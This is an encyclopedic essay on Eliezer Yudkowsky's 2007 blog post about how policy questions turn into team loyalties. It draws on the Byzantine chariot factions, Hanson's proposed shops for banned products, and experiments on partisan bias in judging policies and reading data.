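# "Blue or Green on Regulation?": Yudkowsky on policy questions that become team loyalties

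## Where the post came from: chariot factions and two misread remarks

*Blue or Green on Regulation?* is a short blog post, dated 15 March 2007, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that predicting harm from free markets does not mean supporting regulation. He says each political camp is often right about the damage the other's policy would cause, so people should estimate case by case how much to regulate.

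The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that Yudkowsky then wrote with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had remarked there, twice in about a week, that people who are free to buy what they like will sometimes buy something that hurts them. Some readers concluded that he wanted regulation. The title refers to this mistake. "Blue" and "Green" are his stand-ins for any two rival political camps, and in this post the Blues favour free markets while the Greens favour regulation. He took the colours from the racetracks of the Roman Empire.

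### The racing fans

Rome had four chariot-racing teams, the Reds, Whites, Blues and Greens. By the sixth century, when the emperor ruled from Constantinople, most fans supported the Blues or the Greens. They filled the Hippodrome, the city's racetrack, chanted at the emperor when he attended, and fought each other in the streets, sometimes to the death. The historian Procopius, who lived through the worst of the violence, wrote of "a hostility which has no cause" that overrode ties of marriage, kinship and friendship and could set brothers against each other.

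The two factions once joined forces. In January 532 the scaffold broke while the authorities were executing several rioters from both sides, and two of the condemned, a Blue and a Green, survived and took refuge in a church. Both factions begged the emperor Justinian for mercy. He gave no answer, and during the races of 13 January the crowd dropped its rival cheers for a common shout of *nika* ("win"), which gave the Nika riot its name. Over the next few days the rioters burned much of the city centre, forced Justinian to dismiss three unpopular officials and proclaimed a rival emperor. Justinian's chamberlain Narses then bribed some of the Blues back to the emperor's side, and soldiers killed the crowd that remained in the Hippodrome, about 30,000 people by Procopius's count.

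One of Yudkowsky's readers commented that the Blues and Greens were really Catholics and Monophysites (Christians who held that Christ had a single nature), but had forgotten which was which. Older historians had said much the same, and often added that landowners backed the Blues and traders the Greens. The British classicist Alan Cameron challenged this view in *Circus Factions* (1976), finding no steady link between a colour and a class, a district or a creed. The old view put the Monophysites with the Greens, but Justinian's wife Theodora sympathised with the Monophysites and backed the Blues. Cameron saw the factions as sports fans with a growing part in court ceremony, where they led the ritual cheering of the emperor. He argued that they had no programme and that most of their violence resembled that of football hooligans. Later historians have largely followed him on class and creed,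 although some think he left too little room for politics in the riots, and the rioters' demand in 532 that three officials be dismissed does look political.

If Cameron is right, the comparison with modern politics is stronger in one respect, because the factions show that people can hate and kill for a colour with nothing else at stake. A furious dispute therefore doesn't prove that the people in it disagree about anything. But the comparison is also weaker, because modern parties do have policies. Someone who supports free markets holds a view about how the world works, and may have reached it by thinking about prices and incentives rather than by joining a team. The Blues and Greens had no views on regulation that loyalty could have distorted, so their case is no evidence of how often people reach such views by reasoning.

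### The colour of the sky

Yudkowsky invented the missing policies in *A Fable of Science and Politics* (2006). It opens with the historical factions, the line from Procopius, and Edward Gibbon's remark that anyone who wanted high office in state or church needed a faction's support. It then moves to an imaginary future in which a society has fled underground and sealed the entrances. After many generations, the society knows the surface only from scraps of old writing, one of which describes the sky as "cerulean". Some people say the word means blue and others say green, and the society has split into Blues and Greens over the question.

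The quarrel began with open killing and has since settled into a truce, but almost every public question now has a Blue side and a Green side. Blues want taxes on incomes and stricter marriage laws, while Greens want taxes on merchants' sales and easier divorce. Blues believe that the Earth is a spherical rock at the centre of the universe. Greens believe that it is a flat rock orbiting something called a Sun, so each side is right about one thing and wrong about the other. None of these positions follows from any of the others. Individuals sometimes depart from their side's positions, but seldom by much.

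Then a small earthquake interrupts a sightseeing trip by six people in the upper caverns. On the way back, one of them follows a draught of strange air up a disused passage and comes out under the open sky, which is blue. Yudkowsky tells the ending six times, with a different person going up each time.

Aditya, a Blue, remembers every argument and every contested promotion she has had with a Green, and declares the truce over. Barron, a Green, thinks of a Green town where a Blue army massacred the inhabitants, and screams at the sky for siding with the murderers. Charles, a Blue professor, has always taught that both views deserve equal respect. He decides to come back alone the next day and block off the passage. Daria, a Green all her life, concludes that she must now be a Blue and wonders whether her family will forgive her. Eddin, another Green, laughs at the stupidity of it all and tries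 to think of a way to keep the news from destroying their world. Ferris, whose colour Yudkowsky never gives, is delighted to learn what colour the sky is and goes exploring.

Ferris is plainly the one to admire, but Daria is more instructive. She is honest and brave and gets the fact right, yet she still treats accepting it as switching sides. She leaves the cave as "Daria the Blue", even though the color of the sky has no bearing on divorce law.

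Several readers doubted that the discovery would settle anything. One expected the Greens to run a spectral analysis, find some green in the light and start a new debate about definitions. Another pointed out that people who had grown up under bad artificial light might well see the sky differently, and that some languages, including Hawaiian, have a single word for the colours of the sky and vegetation. A third said that Ferris would die the moment he met Aditya, whereas Daria could expect a cautious welcome. That last remark has some force, because people in a town this divided need to know which team they are on to stay safe, even if it biases their beliefs about the sky.

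Yudkowsky had an easier task in the Fable than in the later post, because the Fable's central question has an answer that anyone can see by walking up the corridor. Nobody can find the right amount of regulation just by looking, and regulation was the subject on which he was taken for a partisan some ten weeks later.

### The shops for banned products

Hanson was due to argue in a debate at George Mason University on 7 March 2007 that paternalism, meaning policy that limits people's choices for their own benefit, is arrogance rather than altruism. He tried out his case in advance in *Paternalism Is About Bias* (2007). A government that thinks a drug is dangerous can usually issue a warning instead of a ban. Hanson therefore proposed letting special "would have banned" stores sell anything regulators would otherwise have outlawed, but only to customers who pass a test showing they know the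 regulators disapprove. He said no government allows such stores because people would shop there, since they don't always believe regulators, just as children don't always believe their parents. Regulators think citizens are biased, citizens think the same of regulators, and each group is likely to underestimate its own bias. Hanson concluded that without better evidence about who is right, a ban is an unsupported claim to superior judgement.

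Yudkowsky replied in the comments, and *Some wisdom on paternalism* (Notes from the Underground, 2007) reproduced the reply on 3 March. The full wording is more balanced than the dispute about it would suggest, and it would be hard to read as a defence of regulation. Yudkowsky called the matter a "brutal tradeoff". If the stores open, some customers "whose sole fault was to be born stupid" will be harmed by what they buy, and they won't necessarily deserve it. But the stores would also bring benefits, such as access to important medicines that the US drug regulator would take another five years to approve, and plenty of people besides the clever would share in them. He added that society cannot bear to think of itself as lacking compassion, so it imposes regulations whether or not the benefits exceed the costs.

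Yudkowsky reported the same day, in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), that some readers had taken the remark as an argument for regulation anyway. He gave a more vivid version there, in which a poor, honest, badly educated mother of five goes into one of Hanson's stores, buys "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and dies. He wrote that he was "just making a factual observation" and asked why anyone had heard it differently. His answer was that people treat arguments as soldiers, so admitting a drawback of their own policy feels like treason.

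He then described how each camp leaves the dead woman out of its account. Some libertarians say that a customer who walks past a clear warning sign deserves what happens to her. Some supporters of regulation say that regulators can learn to choose rationally and in the consumer's interest. Yudkowsky thought both claims were attractive because, if true, each would leave the policy it supports with no drawbacks. His example of a truly tough-minded person admits that the acid is a horrible death and that the mother did nothing to deserve it, but keeps the shops open because a cost-benefit calculation favours doing so. This is the only decision he imagines anyone making in the post, and it agrees with Hanson's position.

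Yudkowsky is the main source for how widespread the misreading was, and he gives no names or numbers. Hanson offers some support in a note he added to his own post, where he observed that many commenters were defending paternalism as protection for the very stupid and asked whether they would accept the stores with a minimum IQ for entry. He did not say whether he counted Yudkowsky among them. Other readers understood Yudkowsky's comment. Notes from the Underground took it as an explanation of why cost-benefit arguments never persuade the public, and praised it. A commenter under Hanson's post quoted the sentence about people getting hurt and asked whether the people most at risk want the protection. Yudkowsky's complaint seems fair to some readers, but there is no way to tell how many.

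### Burch's Law

Yudkowsky made the second misread remark on 8 March, about an observation of Greg Burch's that he liked so much he named it Burch's Law. Burch had been complaining about sport-utility vehicles, which he considered very badly designed, and had said that if people have a right to be stupid, the market will respond by supplying as much stupidity as can be sold.

Yudkowsky added that Burch did not want to ban or regulate these cars. Burch thought that people should have the right to be stupid, and he was willing to say openly what the consequences would be. Yudkowsky could think of two explanations for this candour. Burch might be so firmly libertarian that no bad consequence could have changed his mind, which would make the consequences easy to admit, or he might just be good at reasoning.

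Yudkowsky saw a more general rule behind the law, that a good ethical reason for an action does not exempt anyone from its consequences. He gave the example of cars, which killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year worldwide, about 2% of all deaths. The dead included pedestrians and small children who never chose to get into a car. No one sends the manufacturers to prison. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should, and he drove a car himself, but the deaths still happened.

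The discussion in the comments soon moved from the law to the manners of SUV drivers and whether a lottery ticket can ever be a good buy. One commenter attacked a remark by an SUV owner, mistakenly believing Yudkowsky had written it, and had to apologise. Another explained why lottery tickets almost never pay, then immediately added that this was no reason to ban their sale. The disclaimer was irrelevant to the arithmetic, but the commenter evidently expected that someone would otherwise take the explanation as a call for a ban.

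Yudkowsky had included a similar disclaimer on Burch's behalf, but readers still misread the remark. A week later, after one more post on related matters, he wrote *Blue or Green on Regulation?* to insist that Burch's Law was also a prediction. The misreading was somewhat understandable, since a sentence about markets selling stupidity sounds like a jibe at markets, and it was his second remark in a row about harm caused by freedom.

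### What became of the post

The post never became one of Yudkowsky's well-known ones. It has 40 comments on LessWrong, the forum that launched in 2009 and to which his Overcoming Bias writings later moved. The post about the banned-products shops has 187, and "Politics Is the Mind-Killer", his general warning of 18 February 2007 about political examples, has 243. The post now appears mostly in lists, such as LessWrong's tag page *Blues & Greens (metaphor)* and the old LessWrong Wiki's entry *Color politics*, both of which also include the Fable.

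In 2011 volunteers on the forum were reposting Yudkowsky's early writings in order, roughly one a day, for new discussion, and they reached this one in May. LessWrong's rerun of *Blue or Green on Regulation?* (2011) contains three short summaries from the site's wiki and a handful of new comments. One reader reports thinking, on reading the post, that any attempt to regulate makes things worse, then noticing that this was not the real objection. The reader opposed regulation because it involves initiating force, and the claim about bad results had only accompanied that objection. Another reader warned that being rational does not mean finding better arguments for the same conclusion.

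LessWrong later grouped many of the old posts into sequences, but the page for the sequence "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" does not list this post. The post is also absent from *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book that collects more than 300 of Yudkowsky's essays. The book includes the Fable in a part on fake beliefs, and the essay about the mother of five and the acid drink in a part on politics.

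## The argument of the post, and the objections to it

Yudkowsky begins his argument by distinguishing predictions from policy stances. "If this shop opens, some customers will die" is a prediction, which anyone could test by opening the shop and counting the deaths. To get from that prediction to the stance "This shop should stay shut", a reader also needs an estimate of what happens if the shop stays shut and a view about how to weigh the two outcomes. Yudkowsky had given his readers only the prediction, but some of them filled in the rest and took the result for his opinion.

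Burch's Law has the same form. Its LessWrong page adds the corollary that the market can exploit any bias to sell people things they don't really want. The corollary could be false, at least in some trades, if sellers do better by warning customers about a rival's bad product. A firm believer in free markets can accept the law without contradiction, as Burch did.

Yudkowsky had offered an explanation for why listeners supply the missing steps so quickly two days earlier, in *The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality*. He wrote that people weigh a question as if on a pair of scales, where anything that pushes one pan down must lift the other. He cited an experiment by Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), in which people who read about the benefits of nuclear power then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. If the two pans are "for regulation"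 and "against regulation", a death in an unregulated shop has to go into one of them. Yudkowsky preferred a notebook, with a separate line for each fact. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, volunteers explain that a single running total of pros and cons misleads when a question has more than two possible answers, and "How much should the state regulate?" has many.

He then asks readers to imagine that both camps are mostly right about the harm the other's policy would do. In this scenario, the Greens are right that a free market would leave many people, in the LessWrong Wiki's version, "crushed by powers far beyond their understanding", without deserving it. The Blues are right that regulators are fallible people with poor incentives, hitting a delicate system with a sledgehammer. The post is usually summarized as saying that both sides are often right about the terrible things that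 will follow from the other's advice. Robert Zahra (2009), not Yudkowsky, wrote that sentence, in a long list of one-line digests called *Overcoming Bias Summaries*. Zahra states as fact what Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine. Yudkowsky plainly believes it too, but he doesn't argue for it.

Yudkowsky could have used American drug regulation as an example, because people have rightly complained of both too little and too much regulation by the same agency. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which no law required it to test, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. By the 1970s American heart patients were waiting years longer than British ones for some uses of beta blockers, partly because of the approval system that had grown out of that law.

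If both kinds of harm are real, neither "more regulation" nor "less regulation" can be right in general. People have to estimate how much regulation each case needs. A summary on LessWrong's rerun of the post calls this "a superior third option".

### Arguments as soldiers

Most of the psychology in the post comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which Yudkowsky had published 25 days earlier. He opens that essay by arguing that, among our distant ancestors, losing a political argument could get a person killed, while being on the winning side could bring allies, wealth and sex. On this account, people who argue about the minimum wage today are using instincts that evolved for much more dangerous quarrels.

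Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary reasons for loyalty to a side obvious and cites no evidence for them. The evolutionary explanation may well be right, but his argument about regulation doesn't depend on it. Someone's opinion of drug approvals has almost no effect on drug approvals, but it may considerably affect their friendships. That alone would give them enough reason to stay loyal to a side.

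Yudkowsky's argument depends on his claim that once people know which side they are on, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy. He adds that people who weigh evidence fairly in their scientific work can lose that ability as soon as a question has a Blue and a Green answer.

The obligation covers arguments as well as conclusions, which leads to the misreading. Someone can support the banned-products shops and still say that the shops would kill people. But a listener who would never say such a thing about their own policy assumes that nobody else would either, and concludes that the speaker opposes the shops.

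LessWrong's *Arguments as soldiers* connects the idea to the common metaphor of argument as war, which underlies adversarial debate in politics, law and academia. It calls this approach an immature way to make private decisions. The exception for law seems right. A trial can make good use of two lawyers who each fight for one side, because a neutral judge or jury makes the decision. A reader of a blog post about drug regulation has to be the judge, and can't do that while fighting for one side.

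*Politics is the Mind-Killer* gives narrower practical advice than its title suggests. Yudkowsky tells people making a point about science or reasoning not to illustrate it with current politics. His bad example comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers study how a program should handle general rules that conflict. In a standard puzzle, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and the question is whether he was a pacifist. Any pair of conflicting rules would have illustrated the problem, but this one stirs up readers' political feelings and may make Republican students feel unwelcome. If the point is about politics, he suggests using Louis XVI and the French Revolution as the example.

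Yudkowsky also says he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even neutral. He thinks someone writing about a campaign to ban evolution from schools should discuss the campaign, but shouldn't blame the entire Republican Party. In a footnote he says he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat. He evidently expected readers to wonder, and in March he complained about having to give such assurances.

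By then he was also ignoring his own advice about using examples from current politics. The shops and the US drug regulator are subjects of American political dispute, and calling the parties by colours does little to disguise that. He could hardly have avoided this, since his subject was regulation, but readers reacted as he had warned other writers they would.

### A shop with invented numbers

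Suppose, with invented figures, that one of Hanson's shops opens in a city. In a year, 40 customers die because of things they bought there, and 70 others live because they could buy drugs that the regulator had delayed. Counting only lives, the city is better off by 30.

If the shop caused 90 deaths and still saved 70 people, the city would be 20 lives worse off and the shop should close. Yet the Greens would still be right that the shop kills innocent people, and the Blues would still be right that a ban would kill patients. The two camps could go on proving these points forever without learning whether the shop causes 40 deaths or 90, and the decision depends on that number.

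The same figures show why compromise is no substitute for estimating. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Yudkowsky warns against the idea that wisdom means an even compromise between the two most publicized positions. If the city compromised by opening the shop every other day, it would halve both the deaths and the rescues.

| Invented case | Always open | Open half the time | Always shut |
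| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 deaths, 70 rescued | 30 lives gained | 15 gained | 0 |
| 90 deaths, 70 rescued | 20 lives lost | 10 lost | 0 |

As long as deaths and rescues rise in proportion to opening hours, the best choice is either to open fully or not at all. Half-opening only guarantees that the city avoids the worst result.

A better rule would use what people know about the products. Suppose the shop may sell only medicines that another rich country has already approved, and that in the first case this prevents 35 of the 40 deaths but also prevents 10 of the 70 rescues. Then 5 people die and 60 are saved, a net gain of 55 lives, which is a better result than either camp's proposal gives. This seems the most useful part of Yudkowsky's conclusion, because people arguing about whether regulation is good have no particular reason to look for such a rule.

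Yudkowsky had been asking people for specific rules for years. On a mailing list in May 2003, he challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe "Singularity" (the arrival of machines more intelligent than people). He said nobody had met the challenge so far. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he didn't claim to know all the answers about how to regulate. Hibbard's reply is reasonable, since people often notice a danger before anyone has drafted a rule against it. But it covers only one side of the subtraction, the danger without regulation, which is the 40 or the 90. Judging a rule also requires asking how much of that danger it would remove and what its drawbacks would be.

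The harder problem with "case by case" is deciding who makes the estimates. If the regulator makes them, the Blues' complaint applies again, because an official with poor incentives will produce poor estimates. An official who is blamed for every poisoned customer, but never for a patient who died waiting, will count the 40 carefully and hardly look for the 70. Someone who has watched this happen many times could sensibly adopt a presumption against new rules and demand strong evidence before giving it up. From outside, that presumption looks a lot like Blue loyalty, except that enough evidence would overturn it.

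### What listeners can fairly infer

Inferring a policy stance from a prediction like Yudkowsky's is often a good guess, though he treats it as a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters of regulation mention the harm markets do in 60% of conversations on the subject, and opponents mention it in 15%. A listener who initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be on either side, and then hears the stranger mention this harm, should put the odds of support at 60 to 15, or an 80% chance. This inference doesn't require anyone to be irrational or to treat arguments as soldiers.

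So the objection is sound, but it concerns the speaker's politics. The calculation gives no information about whether the shop will kill anyone. If both sides mention only real deaths, the deaths are real whoever mentions them. Yudkowsky ought to worry less about wrong guesses about his politics than about people going from "this person is probably a Green" to "so I can discount what they say about the shop", which is a mistake.

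His readers also had more evidence than a stranger's remark. On a blog with a libertarian co-author, perhaps one writer in five favours regulation. The same remark then raises the chance that he is a supporter from 20% to 50%. But his comment on the shops also mentioned the benefits of faster access to medicines. If opponents of regulation who bring up market harm add something of that kind 80% of the time, and supporters only 10%, the chance that he was a supporter falls to about 11%. Readers who still took him for one had ignored half of what he wrote. With Burch's Law they had a better excuse, because he didn't state his own view.

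Selective reporting raises a more awkward difficulty. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), which LessWrong files under the same Blue and Green tag as Yudkowsky's post, Zack Davis shows that the same true statement can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. His example borrows a coin from one of Yudkowsky's own essays. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A reporter flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

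Davis, whose subtitle refers to "the Tragedy of the Green Rationalists", worries about a community whose members never lie but leave out whatever would embarrass the Greens, until the whole group is wrong about the world. This weakens the idea that a prediction can stand entirely alone. Anyone who hears a series of true reports about people dying in unregulated markets, and none about people dying while they wait for approvals, needs to know how the speaker chose them. Yudkowsky considered telling the other side at length, but felt he shouldn't have to among people who study bias. By Davis's reasoning he should mention the other side, at least when he makes several such remarks in a row, because listeners can't see the facts he left out and he can supply them in a sentence or two.

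Extra sentences don't always help, though. In 2017 Yudkowsky objected to the economist Bryan Caplan's theory that the Left is anti-market and the Right is anti-Left. The objection, published on Econlib (2017), the economics site where Caplan blogged, describes an argument about a worker who earns $8 an hour. One person says that the government should give the worker more money and leave the wage alone. The other hears a claim that $8 is a wise and fair wage, and can't believe the first person's loud denials. Readers in 2007 had taken Yudkowsky for an enemy of the market, while the speaker in this example seems too fond of it. This suggests that listeners are reacting to the claim and not to anything they know about the person.

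Yudkowsky's remedy was to pay close attention to what people say they believe and don't believe. He pointed out that most of the Left would deny being anti-market. Caplan (2017) replied that people on the Right would also say they were *for* various things and not just anti-Left, and that he hadn't meant his theory to predict how people describe themselves. Caplan has a point, because anyone can easily say "I'm not against markets", and a denial that everyone makes isn't evidence. "Give them the money and leave the wage alone" is much better evidence, since hardly anyone who wanted a higher minimum wage would say it.

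### Objections that no death count would settle

A commenter in LessWrong's rerun of the post noticed that his real objection to regulation was to the use of force. His objection is a problem for the worked example, because he would keep the shop open whether the number of deaths was 40 or 90. To him, closing it means threatening a shopkeeper who has forced nobody to buy anything.

Yudkowsky's last step, from "both policies do harm" to "estimate the harm in each case", assumes that consequences decide the matter, and the post doesn't argue for this assumption. People who believe in a right to buy what they like, or who think it wicked to sell poison to the desperate whatever else the shop sells, are not making an error of reasoning when they decline to estimate the harm.

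The earlier steps of the argument still hold. Someone who opposes regulation on principle has the least need to believe that regulation always makes things worse. They can admit that a particular rule would save 20 lives and still oppose it.

Yudkowsky later suggested a way to find out which kind of objection a person really has. In September 2011, four months after the rerun, he wrote *Is That Your True Rejection?* for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He was replying to the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued there that findings about human nature favour libertarian politics. Yudkowsky asked whether the reasons people give for a political view are their real reasons for holding it. His test is to imagine that the stated reason fails. If a libertarian would still oppose a certain safety rule after learning that it worked perfectly, arguing with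 them about whether it works wastes everyone's time. The test is just as uncomfortable for a Green who cites deaths in the shop but would want it closed even if there were none.

Many people think the state needs a very good reason to use force, but that enough deaths would be one. Someone with this view might close the shop only if it caused a net 500 deaths a year in the city. They would leave it open at 20, which someone who only counts lives would not, but they still need to know whether the number is 20 or 2,000. Rights make estimates irrelevant only for people who would accept any number of deaths, and there are probably fewer of them than the rhetoric suggests.

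### Keeping out of politics

A separate dispute is about readers who took the slogan "Politics is the mind-killer" more seriously than the essay. The phrase became a common way to end a discussion on LessWrong. In January 2012 the user thomblake objected in a post called *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised against needless political examples, and that the forum had drifted towards treating political subjects themselves as off limits. He proposed relaxing the norm. He is clearly right about the text, since the essay's last paragraph contains the passage about not being apolitical.

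In *Politics is hard mode* (2014), Rob Bensinger, another writer in the community, objected to the term "mind-killer". He argued that it makes politics sound like a poison that affects everyone equally, and that it is easily turned into an insult, since anyone who brings up a political subject can be dismissed as "mind-killed". His replacement, "hard mode", comes from video games and treats the difficulty as a matter of degree. Some subjects are harder than others, and a subject that is hard for one person may be easier for another. The term also implies that people can get better at discussing politics with practice.

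A 2011 thread on abortion gives the norm some support. The thread, which LessWrong also files under the Blue and Green tag, has 158 comments and a score of 17, while the Fable has 102 comments and a score of 397. Many people wanted to argue about abortion, and few thought the post worth recommending. This is only one thread, but a forum meant to teach beginners to reason could reasonably decide that it doesn't need more like it.

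Staying out of policy questions can't be a rule for life. Someone has to decide how long a drug company must wait, and if the people most worried about bias abstain, people who worry about it less will decide. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in February 2007, when he called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality but a terrible one in which to learn it. His advice doesn't explain how to get from learning rationality to applying it in politics, though Bensinger's version at least suggests a way.

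## Experiments on whether party loyalty decides policy views

Yudkowsky used his account of political loyalty to explain a few blog comments, but psychologists can test it. If he is right, a party's endorsement should change how people judge a policy, even when they can read what the policy does. People who hear that something has benefits should start to think it has few drawbacks. People should also make more mistakes with figures when the right answer embarrasses their side. Experiments show that endorsements change opinions, sometimes a great deal, but the evidence that loyalty makes people worse at reasoning is much weaker.

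### A welfare plan with the wrong label

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. He chose 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with clear party leanings and strong feelings about welfare. Some read about a generous plan, which gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. The report also said that the plan was supported by either 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives, or the reverse.

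The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), with these average results:

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Switching the party label changed liberals' ratings by about 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8. Cohen concluded that the label had reduced the influence of the plan's content to nothing, but his own averages don't quite support that, because the students' ratings still varied with the content. When the other party backed the plan, both groups preferred the version closer to their own ideology, by 1.2 points for liberals and 0.6 for conservatives. When their own party backed it, both groups leaned toward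 the version further from their ideology, and conservatives gave generous welfare the highest score in the table. Cohen hadn't predicted this, and one of his suggested explanations is that people trust politicians more when they depart from their usual positions.

A second experiment, with 54 liberals, confirmed that they could tell the plans apart. Without a label they preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, they gave the harsh plan 5.00 when it was labeled Democratic and the generous plan 3.20 when it was labeled Republican. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the label as much as the rest. The reports had also quoted politicians from both parties, so the students may have been responding to the arguments in those quotations. Cohen therefore gave 29 other liberals the generous plan with no quotations, and telling them that Democrats opposed it still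 lowered support from 5.20 to 4.07.

Cohen's last experiment comes closest to what Yudkowsky described. He asked 49 liberals to read about a job-training programme, and told about half of them that Democrats opposed it. When he invited them to write to a supposed policy institute, 76% of those who hadn't been told the Democrats' position wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who had been told wrote against it. The two groups also imagined the programme differently. Those who hadn't been told wrote about helping poor people to "find employment and support themselves", but some of the others thought it would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor".

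A footnote to this experiment complicates the idea of arguments as soldiers. Cohen had given some students vague arguments for the programme and others scientific evidence that it worked. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme called the vague arguments weak, but they rated the scientific evidence as highly as everyone else did and still opposed the programme. People who treat arguments as soldiers would be expected to attack that evidence. Each group had only about a dozen students, so this result is only suggestive.

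The students were bad at noticing their own conformity. On a seven-point scale, they rated party lawmakers' influence on themselves at 3.43, on the average Democrat at their school at 5.24, and on the average Republican at 5.61.

Cohen's samples were small and made up of committed student partisans, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to the wider public. Each label also revealed both parties' positions, so he couldn't separate following one's own party from rejecting the other. He accepted that liberals might have rejected a harsh enough plan, such as one abolishing all aid, even if Democrats supported it.

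### How benefits make risks look smaller

The experiment behind Yudkowsky's image of the scales was about technologies, not political parties. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues asked 219 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short passage about each technology. Depending on their group, they read that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. They then rated both again.

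The passage on the low risks of nuclear power cut the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it contained no information about benefits. Finucane and colleagues think people judge both risks and benefits from one overall feeling about a technology. They doubt that people are drawing a sensible inference about the real world, since societies tend to ban things that are both useless and dangerous, so among the things still in use, risks and benefits should if anything rise together.

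Individual answers fit the predicted pattern much less consistently than the averages did. In the 657 cases where a student read a passage, it shifted the rating it was meant to shift only half the time. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted, and as Yudkowsky's image of tipping scales suggests, only 45% of the time. It stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The average tendency still seems real, because *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, also found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

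Finucane and colleagues also asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, with a countdown of about five seconds per item for half of them. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. The experiment doesn't show whether people separate risks from benefits when they have time to think, because even the unhurried students spent only about five and a half seconds on each rating, roughly one second more than the hurried ones.

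These results weaken Yudkowsky's explanation in one respect. The students had no obvious team to defend on food preservatives, but their accounts were still one-sided on average. Someone who forgets the customers killed by Hanson's shops may simply like the idea of the shops. Party loyalty can cause such feelings, but people can also have them without it.

### Skin cream and gun control

To estimate harm case by case, as Yudkowsky recommends, people have to read figures correctly. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether politics gets in the way in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government", a paper published in 2017. They gave about 1,100 American adults a table of invented results like this one:

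| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities that banned carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities with no ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people look at the 223 and decide that the ban made crime worse. The right method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial. For half the people in each version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

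On the skin cream question, people who did well on a nine-question test of numerical skill were more likely to answer correctly. On gun control, skill helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Having a right answer that suited their politics raised people's chance of reading the table correctly by 25 percentage points if they had answered three test questions correctly, and by 45 points if they had answered seven correctly. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people check the figures more carefully when they dislike the answer they see at first glance, and otherwise accept it.

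This finding has mostly failed to replicate, and the margin of error on its crucial 20-point difference was 16 points either way. It would otherwise be excellent evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people who weigh evidence fairly in science can lose the ability in politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had blamed failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel that one of the original authors had agreed was good enough. They used the original study's numbers with five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

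People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the subject Kahan had studied, the pattern was if anything reversed, with a large political bias among less numerate people and almost none among more numerate people.

So loyalty seems to distort modestly how people read evidence, and being good with numbers doesn't make the distortion worse. The difficulty of the task is probably a bigger obstacle. In Kahan's experiment, 59% of all answers were wrong. Even in the skin-cream version, which had nothing to do with politics, under 50% of the more numerate half of participants read the table correctly. Many voters would misjudge the death figures from one of Hanson's shops even if the shops weren't a partisan issue.

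### When people know what a policy does

Party labels should matter less when people have other information about a policy. In "Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate" (2011), the political scientist John Bullock reported two experiments in which participants learned both what a policy would do and where the parties stood. The policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did, and the party cues didn't seem to stop them thinking about the policy. Bullock cautioned that people outside experiments rarely know even a little about the policies they judge.

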